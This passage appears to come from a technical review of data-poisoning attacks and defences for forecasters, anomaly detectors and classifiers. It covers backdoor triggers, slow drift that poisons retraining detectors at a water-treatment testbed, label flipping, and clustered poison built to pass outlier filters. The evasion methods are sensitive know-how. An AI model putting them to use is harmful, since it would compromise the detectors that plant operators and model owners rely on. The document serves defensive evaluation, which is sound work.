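| Clean data | 11.5 points | 20.7 points |

In the last row, TDBA's trigger moved the forecasts of clean networks slightly more than those of poisoned ones, so its 18.5 points are poor evidence of a learned backdoor. A trigger changes the input, and a forecaster may respond to that change without any poisoning.

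The SafeTime defence detected 2,759 of the 2,765 channels attacked by BackTime and TDBA and wrongly flagged 124 others. Obioma and colleagues then tested an attacker who could run the whole defence in advance and redesign the patterns it caught. The defence still detected 351 of 352 attacked channels. But on the electricity data, the attacker could restore the 95 detected channels and keep the backdoor in the one it missed. In two versions of this attack, the defence reduced the effect only from 54 to 50 points and from 57 to 56. A low average effect therefore doesn't protect an operator whose decisions depend on one meter. An attack on a single traffic sensor that used few poisoned stretches and a small trigger also escaped detection, though its effect was only 13.5 points.

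The method needs enough clean channels to reconstruct the attacked ones. It wrongly flagged eight of the 21 channels in unpoisoned weather data, which raised the forecasting error by 4.4% on average. Under another attack on the same data, the error tripled from 10.1 to 30.3, although the backdoor was gone. The tests did not include BadTime, and checking the data before training would not protect against an attacker who runs the training.

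The victim models in SafeTime were five transformers and TimesNet, each of which read 12 time steps and predicted 12. The reasoning about averages does not depend on the architecture, and the defence finishes before training begins, so an owner could apply it unchanged to an LSTM's data. Its benefit for an LSTM still needs to be measured.

### Detectors that keep retraining

Factories and water plants use networks to detect faults and attacks. The network learns how the sensors normally behave and raises an alarm when the readings differ too much from its prediction. Equipment ages and demand changes, so operators often retrain the detector on recent data. An attacker who controls a sensor can use this retraining to change which readings the detector treats as normal.

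The attacker first reports a value slightly off the true one, just below the alarm threshold. Since no alarm sounds, the false reading enters the next training set, and the retrained detector expects something closer to it. The attacker can then move a little further. Suppose the planned attack requires a false reading that is $A$ away from normal, the threshold is $\tau$, and each retraining moves the prediction by a share $r$ of the latest gap. The number of retrainings needed is about

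$$n = \frac{A-\tau}{r\tau}$$

With $A=1$, $\tau=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, the attack goes undetected after eight retrainings. Halving the threshold $\tau$ to 0.1 raises the number of retrainings to 18. In practice, clean data in the training set pull the prediction back, and a prediction that moves too far causes false alarms on normal readings.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested poisoning attacks against an anomaly detector on SWaT, a data set from a small water-treatment plant built for research. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, and could falsify sensor readings before they reached the plant's controller. One poisoning method moved the false readings towards the planned attack in steps as large as the detector would accept, and the other used back-gradient optimisation. Ten recorded attacks in SWaT involved suitable sensor readings,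 and poisoning failed for all ten. They concluded that detectors for physical systems may be harder to poison than image or malware classifiers.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) got the opposite result in their next study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They tried to hide seven of the same ten attacks and succeeded with most of them. The table shows how the result depended on the number of time steps the detector modelled at once. Each poisoning sample is a stretch of false sensor data, and the attacker had at most 300 attempts.

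| Steps modelled at once | Attacks hidden, direct steps | Samples needed | Attacks hidden, back-gradient | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

The data are a likely reason for the reversal. SWaT records only the false readings during an attack, while the attacker in these studies would also know the true ones. The first study built its poison from the recorded attacks. The second study's researchers decided that reconstructing the true readings would distort the experiment, so they applied the same changes to normal data instead. Their detectors also monitored only three or four signals for each attack, and a detector that monitored more related signals might more easily detect one that no longer fit the rest. Either way, the first result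 is a weak basis for trusting a detector.

Lower thresholds and longer sequences made the attacks harder. The threshold in these tests was 0.2 for four attacks and 0.1 for the other three, but Kravchik and colleagues found that it could fall to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms. The experiment retrained the detector after each sample, so at a plant that retrains weekly, 39 samples would take about nine months, during which an operator might notice the drift.

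Both studies used autoencoders, which compress a short stretch of readings through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They carry no hidden state from one stretch to the next, so they resemble an MLP more than an LSTM. The attack only requires a detector that learns from its own recent inputs, and an LSTM detector can do that too. An LSTM's longer memory might slow the attacker, as longer sequences did here, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

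### Building a test for a recurrent forecaster

The table lists the kinds of network in each study.

| Study | Task | LSTM | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ermilova and colleagues | Classifying purchases | Two versions | Transformer, convolutional |
| Lin and colleagues | Forecasting | None | Two transformers, one convolutional |
| Xiang and colleagues | Forecasting | None | Two transformers, one convolutional, two MLP-based, Mamba |
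| Obioma and colleagues | Defending forecasters | None | Five transformers, one convolutional |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | Detecting attacks | None | Autoencoder |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Detecting attacks | None | Autoencoder |

The evidence on recurrent forecasters is therefore indirect, and none of the error rates above is a sound estimate for an LSTM that predicts demand or traffic. Anyone who runs such a model has to measure its vulnerability to poisoning, and can draw on these studies for test methods.

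1. Falsify the series first and cut it into windows afterwards. Changing windows separately would simulate an attacker who controls training. Report the number of false readings and the number of windows they enter, and make sure that no window spans both the training and test periods.

2. Train a transformer such as FEDformer on the same poisoned series. If the backdoor works in the transformer but not in the LSTM, the LSTM has probably resisted this attack. If it fails in both, the attack itself may be faulty.

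3. Start with a fixed random trigger, which takes no optimisation. Then optimise a trigger with the LSTM itself as the surrogate, since one made for a transformer may transfer poorly.

4. As for text, compare the poisoned network with a clean one, but run each both with and without the trigger. If the trigger raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in the poisoned network and from 15% to 30% in the clean one, poisoning accounts for 25 of the 40 points.

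5. Vary the trigger's distance from the end of the input, as for text, but do so in training as well as in use. The age data suggest that an LSTM may miss a trigger several hundred steps back.

6. Poison one channel as well as many. A single channel is the hardest case for SafeTime, and it may be all that the attacker needs.

7. For a detector that retrains, replay several months of normal data on the real retraining schedule while one sensor drifts just below the alarm threshold. Count the retrainings until the planned attack passes, then try a lower threshold and longer sequences. Keep a frozen copy of the original detector and run it on the same readings. If its errors grow much faster than in a replay without the attacker, comparing the two detectors could reveal the drift in real use.

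## Finding and removing flipped labels

The owner of a data set can look for flipped labels before training, then delete or correct them. This requires choosing the features used to compare examples, the score that measures how suspicious each label is, and the rule that turns scores into deletions or new labels. Dey and Islam varied these three choices one at a time, and the choice of features mattered most in their tests.

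### A vote among neighbours

Paudice and colleagues compare examples in their original features and let the most similar ones vote.

1. For each training example, find the $k$ other examples closest to it. Euclidean distance suits measurements. For yes-or-no features, Hamming distance counts the features that differ.

2. Find the most common label among these neighbours, and the share of them that carry it.

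3. If the share is at least a threshold $\eta$, set between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

4. If desired, repeat until no label changes.

They tested relabelling against their own greedy search for harmful flips, on the same linear classifier. The defender chose $k$ using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not alter. With 20 of the 100 training labels flipped, relabelling brought the error close to its clean level on the breast-cancer and spam data, and slightly above it on the MNIST 1s and 7s. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels. In further tests on the breast-cancer data, a large $k$ worked better under heavy poisoning, while a small $k$ worked better under little or none. Raising the threshold left more false labels in place.

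Correct labels are most at risk where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expect the vote to change similar shares of both classes there, so that the mistakes roughly balance, but this is doubtful when one class is rare. Suppose harmless files outnumber malicious ones by five to one in the overlap. At least six of a file's ten neighbours will then be harmless about 98% of the time, so the vote relabels nearly all the malicious files there and only 0.2% of the harmless ones. This has the same effect as a one-sided label-flipping attack.

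### When most of the neighbours are wrong

Against scattered flips the vote is very reliable. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, the chance that six or more of ten neighbours have false labels is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{10-j}\approx 0.00015$$

or about once in 7,000 examples. The chance depends on the share of false labels nearby, not in the whole data set.

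| Labels flipped in the neighbourhood | Six or more of ten neighbours wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 63% |

Where 60% of the local labels are false, the vote creates more false labels than it corrects. In a region of 100 examples, it would correct about 10 of the 60 false labels and falsify about 25 of the 40 true ones, leaving 75 false. Repeating the vote would falsify still more. Consulting 50 neighbours would not help if they all lie within the region, because the majority would then be false about 90% of the time.

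An attacker with 1,800 flips can do this, putting 60 false labels into each of 30 such regions. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated flips will require more advanced techniques.

### Confident Learning

A trained classifier can replace the vote. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, divide the training data into four parts, train on three and predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. For each class $j$ they calculate a threshold $t_j$, the average probability these networks assign to class $j$ on examples labelled $j$. If an example has another label but its probability for class $j$ reaches $t_j$, the method counts it as a probable $j$. When several classes qualify, it takes the most probable. In the basic version, the owner deletes the examples that the method counts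 under a class other than their label and trains a new network on the rest.

Separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the average probability, which serves as the threshold, is 0.9 for spam and 0.6 for legitimate mail. The method keeps a message labelled "legitimate" with a spam probability of 0.7, because 0.7 is below the spam threshold. It removes a message labelled "spam" with a 0.65 probability of being legitimate, because 0.65 is above the threshold for legitimate mail.

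Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They flipped labels at random, more often between some classes than others.

| Labels flipped | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| 70% | 27.0% | 32.4% |

Training ran for 350 epochs, so early stopping would probably have narrowed the gap. With 20% of the labels flipped, the method found 86% of the false labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were false. In a set of 50,000 images, it would remove about 8,600 with false labels and 4,200 with true ones. Accuracy improved substantially despite the lost clean data, but that loss would matter more in a small data set.

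They also cleaned Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, using logistic regression on word vectors. In a set of a million reviews with an estimated 24% of labels wrong, cleaning raised accuracy after 50 epochs from 84.4% to about 90%. This overstates the gain to expect elsewhere, because the errors were ones the method was known to find. To get so many errors, the researchers had combined reviews that versions of the same method had already flagged with other reviews.

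The theory behind Confident Learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. This holds for random flips, but not when an attacker chooses which examples to flip. In cross-validation, the network used to check an example is not trained on that example's label, but it is trained on the labels of similar examples. If 60% of the labels in a region are false, about 60% of that region's labels in the three parts used for training are also false. The network may then learn the false label and flag the true ones as errors.

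### Starting from labels that someone has checked

Trusted labels can help correct flipped labels where the flipped ones are in the majority. *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* (Taheri, Javidan and colleagues, 2019) uses them in two defences for Android malware detectors, which describe each app by a list of yes-or-no features. The paper's attack divides the apps into two clusters and flips the labels of apps that fit the other cluster better than their own.

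One defence uses trusted validation data to train a convolutional network and two methods that pass labels along a network of similar examples. It then sets each label by a vote among their three predictions and the given label. The other defence predicts labels with the convolutional network alone. It checks each app by adding it to the validation data and recalculating four measures of how well the clusters match the labels. It keeps the app if the measures change by no more than 0.1 in total.

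With all features, the clustering defence averaged 95% accuracy on the Drebin data set, 97.6% on Contagio and 98.5% on Genome, while neighbour relabelling averaged 80%, 79% and 77%. On one set of Drebin features, the attacked detector missed 49% of the malware. It missed 39% with neighbour relabelling, 10% with the four-way vote and 2% with the clustering defence.

The trusted data were 20% of each data set, a third the size of the training set. A detector trained only on the trusted data might have done nearly as well, but Taheri and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their results therefore show how useful a large trusted set is, but not how much the suspicious data improved the detector after cleaning.

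### Features that never saw the labels

Dey and Islam assume a defender with no trusted labels. They studied FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, with 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels flipped and ResNet-32 as the victim model. They varied the features while keeping the attack and the scores fixed.

Many defences compare examples by the outputs of the last hidden layer of a network trained on the suspicious data. Training pulls those outputs towards the labels, including the false ones. If a dog is labelled "cat", the network learns to represent it more like a cat, which makes the false label look more plausible. Dey and Islam compared these outputs with those of DINOv2, a public image network trained on unlabelled web pictures. As a control, they also used ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

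They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The neighbour score was the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours whose labels differed from its own. In the attack that makes dogs pass as cats, its AUROC was 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.967 on DINOv2's and 0.995 on the control's. The control shows that a network trained on labels can provide excellent features, but the poisoned network's were poor because it had learned the false labels.

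Another score compares each image with a prototype, the average of a class's features. If an image has features $f$ and carries the label $y$, and $m_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, the score is

$$s = \max_c\,(m_c - m_y)^{\top} f$$

The score is zero if the image most resembles its labelled class, and grows as another class fits better. False labels also distort the class averages used as prototypes, so the researchers calculated each prototype, dropped the 20% of the class furthest from it, and recalculated it.

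The table gives average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged examples with false labels, averaged over every possible cutoff in the ranking. A random ranking would score 0.03.

| Features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
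| DINOv2, large | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Control with correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The owner could use less compute by flagging examples on which the poisoned network has a high loss. To catch 90% of the flips this way, the owner would have to delete 14,382 clean images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, compared with 69 and 2,082 using the prototype score on the small DINOv2.

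### The price of deleting too much

Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE, a defence that worked well against FLIP in their tests. Two simpler filters failed on two of the three triggers. SPECTRE extends a method from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). That method trains a network on the suspicious data, takes the hidden features of each class, and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then deletes the examples with the most extreme values in that direction and retrains the network.

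Poison can also shift the average and the spread that this calculation relies on. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, therefore estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples by methods that tolerate outliers. They rescale the features so that clean examples should vary equally in every direction. Any direction with extra variation is then suspicious. With $\tilde h_i$ for the rescaled features of example $i$, the score is

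$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}$$

The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with more excess variation, and $\mathrm{Tr}(Q)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, sets the scale. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) introduced the score to find outliers that lie in several directions at once. The owner also has to guess what share of the data is poisoned. According to *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), SPECTRE deletes up to 1.5 times the guessed share.

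Dey and Islam let SPECTRE remove up to 20% of every class and compared it with prototypes on the small DINOv2. They retrained the victim model after each deletion and averaged the results over three runs.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
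| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on the correct labels reached 92.6%. Both defences stopped the truck attack, but the prototype method did so by deleting 6% of the data. Only 1,500 labels were false, so SPECTRE must have deleted at least 8,500 clean images and the prototype method at least 1,481. The much smaller figure of 69 clean images applies only if the owner stops deleting at exactly 90% of the flips, which requires knowing where they are.

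The rule for choosing which images to delete also needs care. Prototype scores have no natural cut-off, so Dey and Islam set the number of deletions using the neighbour score, which flags an image when more than half of its neighbours disagree with its label. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. In the dog attack, ranking all classes together and deleting the top 2,728 images caught 23% of the poison, and 2,372 of the deleted images came from classes that held almost none of the flips. Deleting the same number within the right class would have caught 81%, but an owner does not know which class that is.

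Independent features also do not work well with every score. Activation clustering ignores labels and looks for a separate group inside each class. Within the attacked class, its AUROC for the dog attack fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned network separated the flipped images from the rest because it had learned to respond to the trigger, which DINOv2 had not.

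### Better detection scores and worse models

The next table compares scores on the DINOv2 features in the dog attack. Each method deleted 2,728 images.

| Score | AUROC | Average precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, share that disagree | 0.967 | 0.35 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Neighbours, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.42 | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.67 | 91.7% | 23.0% |
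| Prototypes, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.73 | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 90.6% | 67.3% |

Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than either prototype score but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. This can happen because AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, while the owner deletes only the top 5%.

Two scores with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many flipped images they help remove. A score that ranks 2,728 clean images first, then all 1,500 flipped images, then the other clean images has an AUROC of 0.944, but deleting its top 2,728 images removes no flipped ones. If a score instead ranked 1,332 of the flipped images first and scattered the others at random among the clean images, its AUROC would be the same, but the same number of deletions would remove 89% of the flipped images.

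Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It separated the prototype scores from the others but was less useful for close comparisons. Trimming the prototypes raised average precision from 0.67 to 0.73, yet attack success was 2.7 points higher. Attack success varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so this reversal may be due to chance. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototypes is far too large to be due to chance.

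Flips also differ in how much they contribute to a backdoor, which retraining measures but no detection score does. In the truck attack, average precision was highest with 200 neighbours, but 500 gave slightly better clean accuracy and lower attack success. Using 500 also removed more examples, which may explain the improvement.

### Classes that look alike

Dey and Islam tested four pairs of classes. Before running any attack, they counted how many source-class images they could relabel as the target class with at most half of each image's neighbours having a different label.

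| Attack | Images that could pass | Success, no defence | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

No truck looks enough like a deer to be mistaken for one, so independent features expose trucks mislabeled as deer. Some dogs look like cats, and about a quarter of the attack survived on the three harder pairs, although for dogs about six percentage points of that were ordinary errors. The amount that survived did not grow with the count, and only one pair had a count of zero, so the table supports at most a rough warning about similar classes.

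The count requires correct labels, which the owner of a suspicious data set lacks. A small trusted sample could still show which classes have neighbours in common. If "fraudulent" and "legitimate" transactions overlap in the chosen features, cleaning will probably miss some of the flipped labels.

### An attacker who knows the score

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's features, suspicion score and code. The attacker ranked possible flips by how much they would help the backdoor, as FLIP does, but could use only those with a suspicion score below a limit.

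The prototype score, which had done best in the earlier tests, caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it in the dog attack. The cruder neighbour score caught 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to evade. Under one strict limit, the attacker found 579 flips that could pass the prototype score but only five that could pass the neighbour score.

Retraining weakened the case for switching to the neighbour score. The table shows attack success after each defence deleted 5% of the data.

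| Score the attacker evades | Cleaning by neighbours | Cleaning by prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototypes | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Deletion lowered attack success by four or five points, while the choice of score changed it by only about two. In the second row, the neighbour score found 45.0% of the flips and the prototype score found 28.4%, but the difference between the resulting models was too small to confirm with three runs.

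Those figures imply that the evasive attacks would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even without deletion, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack, so avoiding detection removed most of the backdoor's strength. In the truck attack, even a loose limit on the neighbour score reduced success from 99.9% to 1.7%. A stronger attacker could redesign the false labels around the limit instead of choosing among existing ones, so these numbers do not measure the defence's worst-case performance.

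### Tables, text and sensor readings

All of these FLIP tests used one photo dataset and one convolutional network, and DINOv2's features already separated the classes in such photos well. A nearest-neighbour vote on those features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The owner of an MLP or a recurrent network usually has no equivalent pretrained model and must find other features that do not depend on the labels.

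For a table of measurements, the original columns are the simplest choice. They worked in Paudice and colleagues' tests, although the weaker results on Android malware show that they are not always enough. The owner should rescale the columns first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance. Irrelevant columns are harder to handle. Suppose one column separates two classes by 2 units and 100 others are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise adds about 200 to the squared distance between two examples, with a standard deviation of about 28, while the useful column adds only 4, so the nearest neighbours are close to a random sample.

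Selecting the columns that best predict the labels would reduce the noise but also let the false labels influence the features. A safer option is to choose columns using expert knowledge or to train an autoencoder, which needs no labels. These features are as independent as DINOv2's if the attacker can change only labels, but not if the attacker can also add or alter inputs.

For text, the owner can average pre-trained word vectors, as Northcutt and colleagues did with the Amazon reviews. The average ignores word order, and their method wrongly flagged sarcastic reviews. A pre-trained sentence encoder should preserve more of the meaning, if nobody has fine-tuned it on the suspicious labels. The LSTM's own hidden state is a poor choice for the same reason the poisoned ResNet's features are. Backdoor Keyword Identification uses that state to find words that control the prediction, not to check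 whether labels agree.

Labelled sensor sequences can be compared using features such as averages, peaks and dominant frequencies, or using the hidden state of a recurrent network trained only to predict the next reading. Another option is to align two sequences in time before measuring the distance between them. These methods don't apply to forecasting, which has no separate labels to check.

The owner can use a trusted sample of a few hundred examples to test whether any of these features are good enough. The owner hides each trusted label and predicts it from the labels of its nearest neighbours. If the predictions are right only 70% of the time, the neighbour rule would flag about 30% of correct labels, so the owner needs better features before deleting anything.

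### Cleaning the data and checking the result

1. Calculate the features without labels and test them on the trusted sample. With DINOv2, the whole process, including retraining, took 1.08 times as long as one training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as one run, because it first has to train a network on the poisoned data.

2. Score every label by both neighbours and prototypes. Count how many examples each rule would delete from each class, especially the rare ones.

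3. Rehearse on a copy of the data with known flips. Use random flips, flips that make up 60% of the labels in a few small regions, and flips in the class that an attacker would most like to hide. Add a label-only backdoor if computing time allows. On the real data the owner cannot measure attack success, because the target and the trigger are unknown.

4. Retrain from scratch after cleaning, with several random seeds. Compare the result with a network trained on the uncleaned copy, and with one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

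5. Record clean accuracy, attack success and the number of clean examples lost. Choose the method by these results instead of by AUROC.

6. Apply the chosen settings to the real data, and have a person check a random sample of the flagged examples. With 200 checked, the estimated share of false labels has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. When people checked 500 labels that Confident Learning had flagged in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found some kind of problem with 58%.

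If most flagged labels turn out to be correct, a person should relabel the examples where possible. Automatic relabelling keeps more data than deletion but can spread the majority label when it is wrong. Dey and Islam tested only deletion.

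## Filtering outliers, and attackers who know the filter

Label checks suit attacks that change only labels. An attacker who adds crafted points can give them any input values the system accepts, and a point far from the rest of its class can strongly influence the model. Outlier filters therefore delete examples whose inputs look unusual for their class.

### What each filter measures

Let $\mu_y$ be the average input of class $y$, its centre, and $\mu_{-y}$ the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example if it lies close enough to its own centre:

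$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y$$

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres:

$$\lvert (x-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\rvert \le s_y$$

A nearest-neighbour filter deletes examples that are far from, say, their fifth-closest neighbour. A loss filter trains a model on all the data and deletes the examples it fits worst. A reconstruction filter finds the few directions in which the data vary most, rebuilds each example from those directions alone, and deletes the examples that differ most from their rebuilt versions. An autoencoder can also rebuild the examples, and it isn't limited to straight directions. The owner usually sets the threshold to delete a fixed share of each class, such as 5%.

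In a two-dimensional example, the positive class is centred at (2, 0) and the negative class at (−2, 0), with 100 examples each. The sphere has a radius of 3, and the slab extends 2 units in either direction along the line between the centres. The attacker wants to add points labelled "positive" that shift the positive class towards the negative one.

| Added point | Distance from centre | Distance along the line | Sphere | Slab |
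|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−28, 0) | 30 | 30 | Deleted | Deleted |
| (2, 10) | 10 | 0 | Deleted | Kept |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | Kept | Deleted |
| (0, 2) | 2.8 | 2 | Kept | Kept |

Without a filter, the single point at (−28, 0) would move the average of the positive class 0.30 units to the left. Fifteen points at (0, 2) move it by 0.26, and both filters keep them all. The filters force the attacker to use about 15 times as many points but do not prevent the attack. A nearest-neighbour filter would not help, because 15 points in one place are each other's neighbours, at a distance of zero.

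### A limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on the harm that any poison can do after passing a filter. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones, and the filter keeps only points in an allowed region $F$. After training, the average loss on the clean data is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(w;x,y)$$

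for any parameters $w$ that the researchers care to try. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the total cannot end up higher than it would be at $w$. At a fixed $w$, the worst the attacker can do is to put all the poison on the allowed point with the highest loss.

Suppose some $w$ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any allowed point. With 30% added poison, the limit is $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified example costs at least 1, so the trained model can misclassify at most 9% of the clean examples. The researchers search for the $w$ that gives the lowest limit. The worst points they find during the search form a real attack, which shows how close the limit is to the damage an attacker can do.

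The limit holds for new data only if the model does about as well on that data as on its training data. The filter must also keep enough of the important clean examples that the model barely changes. Finally, training must find the true minimum of the loss, which it does for an SVM but not for a neural network. In the simplest version, the filter also uses the true class centres, which no real owner knows.

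Steinhardt and colleagues combined the sphere and slab filters and trained SVMs on two sets of images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. Even with 30% added poison, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDb film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

They attribute the difference to the review data's 89,527 word features. Many of these are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so they enlarge the allowed region without moving the classes further apart. In a simplified case with $d$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about $\sqrt d$ from the class centre, so the sphere needs at least that radius. An attacker can place all the poison at that distance in a single direction. Poison equal to 3% of the class then moves the class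 average by about $0.03\sqrt d$, which is 0.04 standard deviations with two features and 2.1 with 5,000. The slab blocks this movement along only one line.

### Filters fitted to poisoned data

A real owner has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. In the two-dimensional example, 50 added points at (0, 2) would move the measured positive centre from (2, 0) to (1.33, 0.67) and tilt the line between the centres. A further point at (−1, 2.5), which both filters would have deleted before, would then pass both.

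When Steinhardt and colleagues fitted the filters to the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the 1s and 7s and to 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% or less, they could still show that both data sets were safe.

Fitting the filter to a trusted sample avoids the problem. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies models that learn from a stream of examples, with filters fitted to clean data. The attacker knows the filter but cannot alter it. Under certain conditions, no amount of poison that passes such a filter can move the model to the attacker's target. The trusted sample has to represent the data well, or the filter will remove unusual but genuine examples.

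### Poison in tight groups

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to pass all five kinds of filter: sphere, slab, nearest-neighbour, loss and reconstruction. They fitted each filter to the poisoned data and used it to delete 5% of each class.

Their attacks keep the poison inside the region that the sphere and slab filters allow. This is easy because a small amount of poison barely moves the class centres. The attacks also put the poison in tight groups to pass the other filters. Points in a group are close to their neighbours, and their loss tends to be low because a model is more likely to fit a group than a single isolated point.

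An attacker facing a two-class SVM or logistic regression can group the poison into copies of just two distinct points, one for each class, without weakening the attack. With the hinge loss, a point that affects training does so in proportion to its input $x$. If ten poison points of one class affect the final model, ten copies of their average have the same total effect. The average also lies inside the allowed region, provided that the region is convex. Deleting exact duplicates would do little to stop the attack, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

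Evading the loss filter takes more care, because which points it deletes depends on the model that results from the attack. Two of the attacks first choose a bad model, called a decoy, which the attacker makes by training on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples. The attacker then looks for poison that pulls training towards the decoy and has a low loss under it. If the attack works, the final model resembles the decoy and fits the poison well, so the loss filter is unlikely to delete the poison.

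The table shows a linear SVM's error with 3% poison added to its training data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews. Each figure is for the filter that worked best against that attack. The spam data come from Enron, an energy company whose emails became public.

| Attack | Error on spam | Error on film reviews | Time to reach 17% error on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Gradient steps on the poison, no decoy | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
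| Solving for poison that produces the decoy | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with a decoy | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The decoy made a large difference. Without it, the loss filter held the min-max attack to 10.0% error on the spam data.

Koh and colleagues consider the sphere filter essential, since without it an attacker can change the model at will. The slab filter reduced the error by a few more percentage points. The nearest-neighbour and reconstruction filters added almost no protection, because clustered poisoned points passed them easily.

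The attack again had little effect on images of 1s and 7s, but it worked on the full set of ten MNIST digits. There, 3% poison raised a linear SVM's error from 7.5% to 15.2% with the sphere filter and to 13.7% with the loss filter.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test set and the type of model. When the owner used a different loss function, or trained for only one pass through the data, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. A loss filter may therefore give some protection to an owner who keeps the training method secret, although secrecy is unreliable.

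### Filters on multi-layer perceptrons

The argument about averages fails for an MLP, because the hidden layers make a point's effect on training a complicated function of its input. The limit calculated by Steinhardt and colleagues also fails, because an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum. Koh and colleagues add that an attack on a neural network might work with one random seed and fail with another. For these reasons, their error rates cannot be applied to an MLP. The filters still have the same weakness, because they check whether each example looks unusual, and an attacker can do harm with many examples that each look ordinary.

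Lu and colleagues tested three filters against TGDA, their attack that trains a generator to produce poison, on MNIST with 3% added poison. One filter deleted the 3% of examples with the highest loss. Another deleted the 3% with the greatest estimated influence on the trained parameters. The third, Sever, found the direction in which the examples' gradients varied most and deleted the 3% that were most extreme in that direction. The table gives the accuracy lost to the attack, in percentage points.

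| Model | No filter | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Three-layer MLP | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
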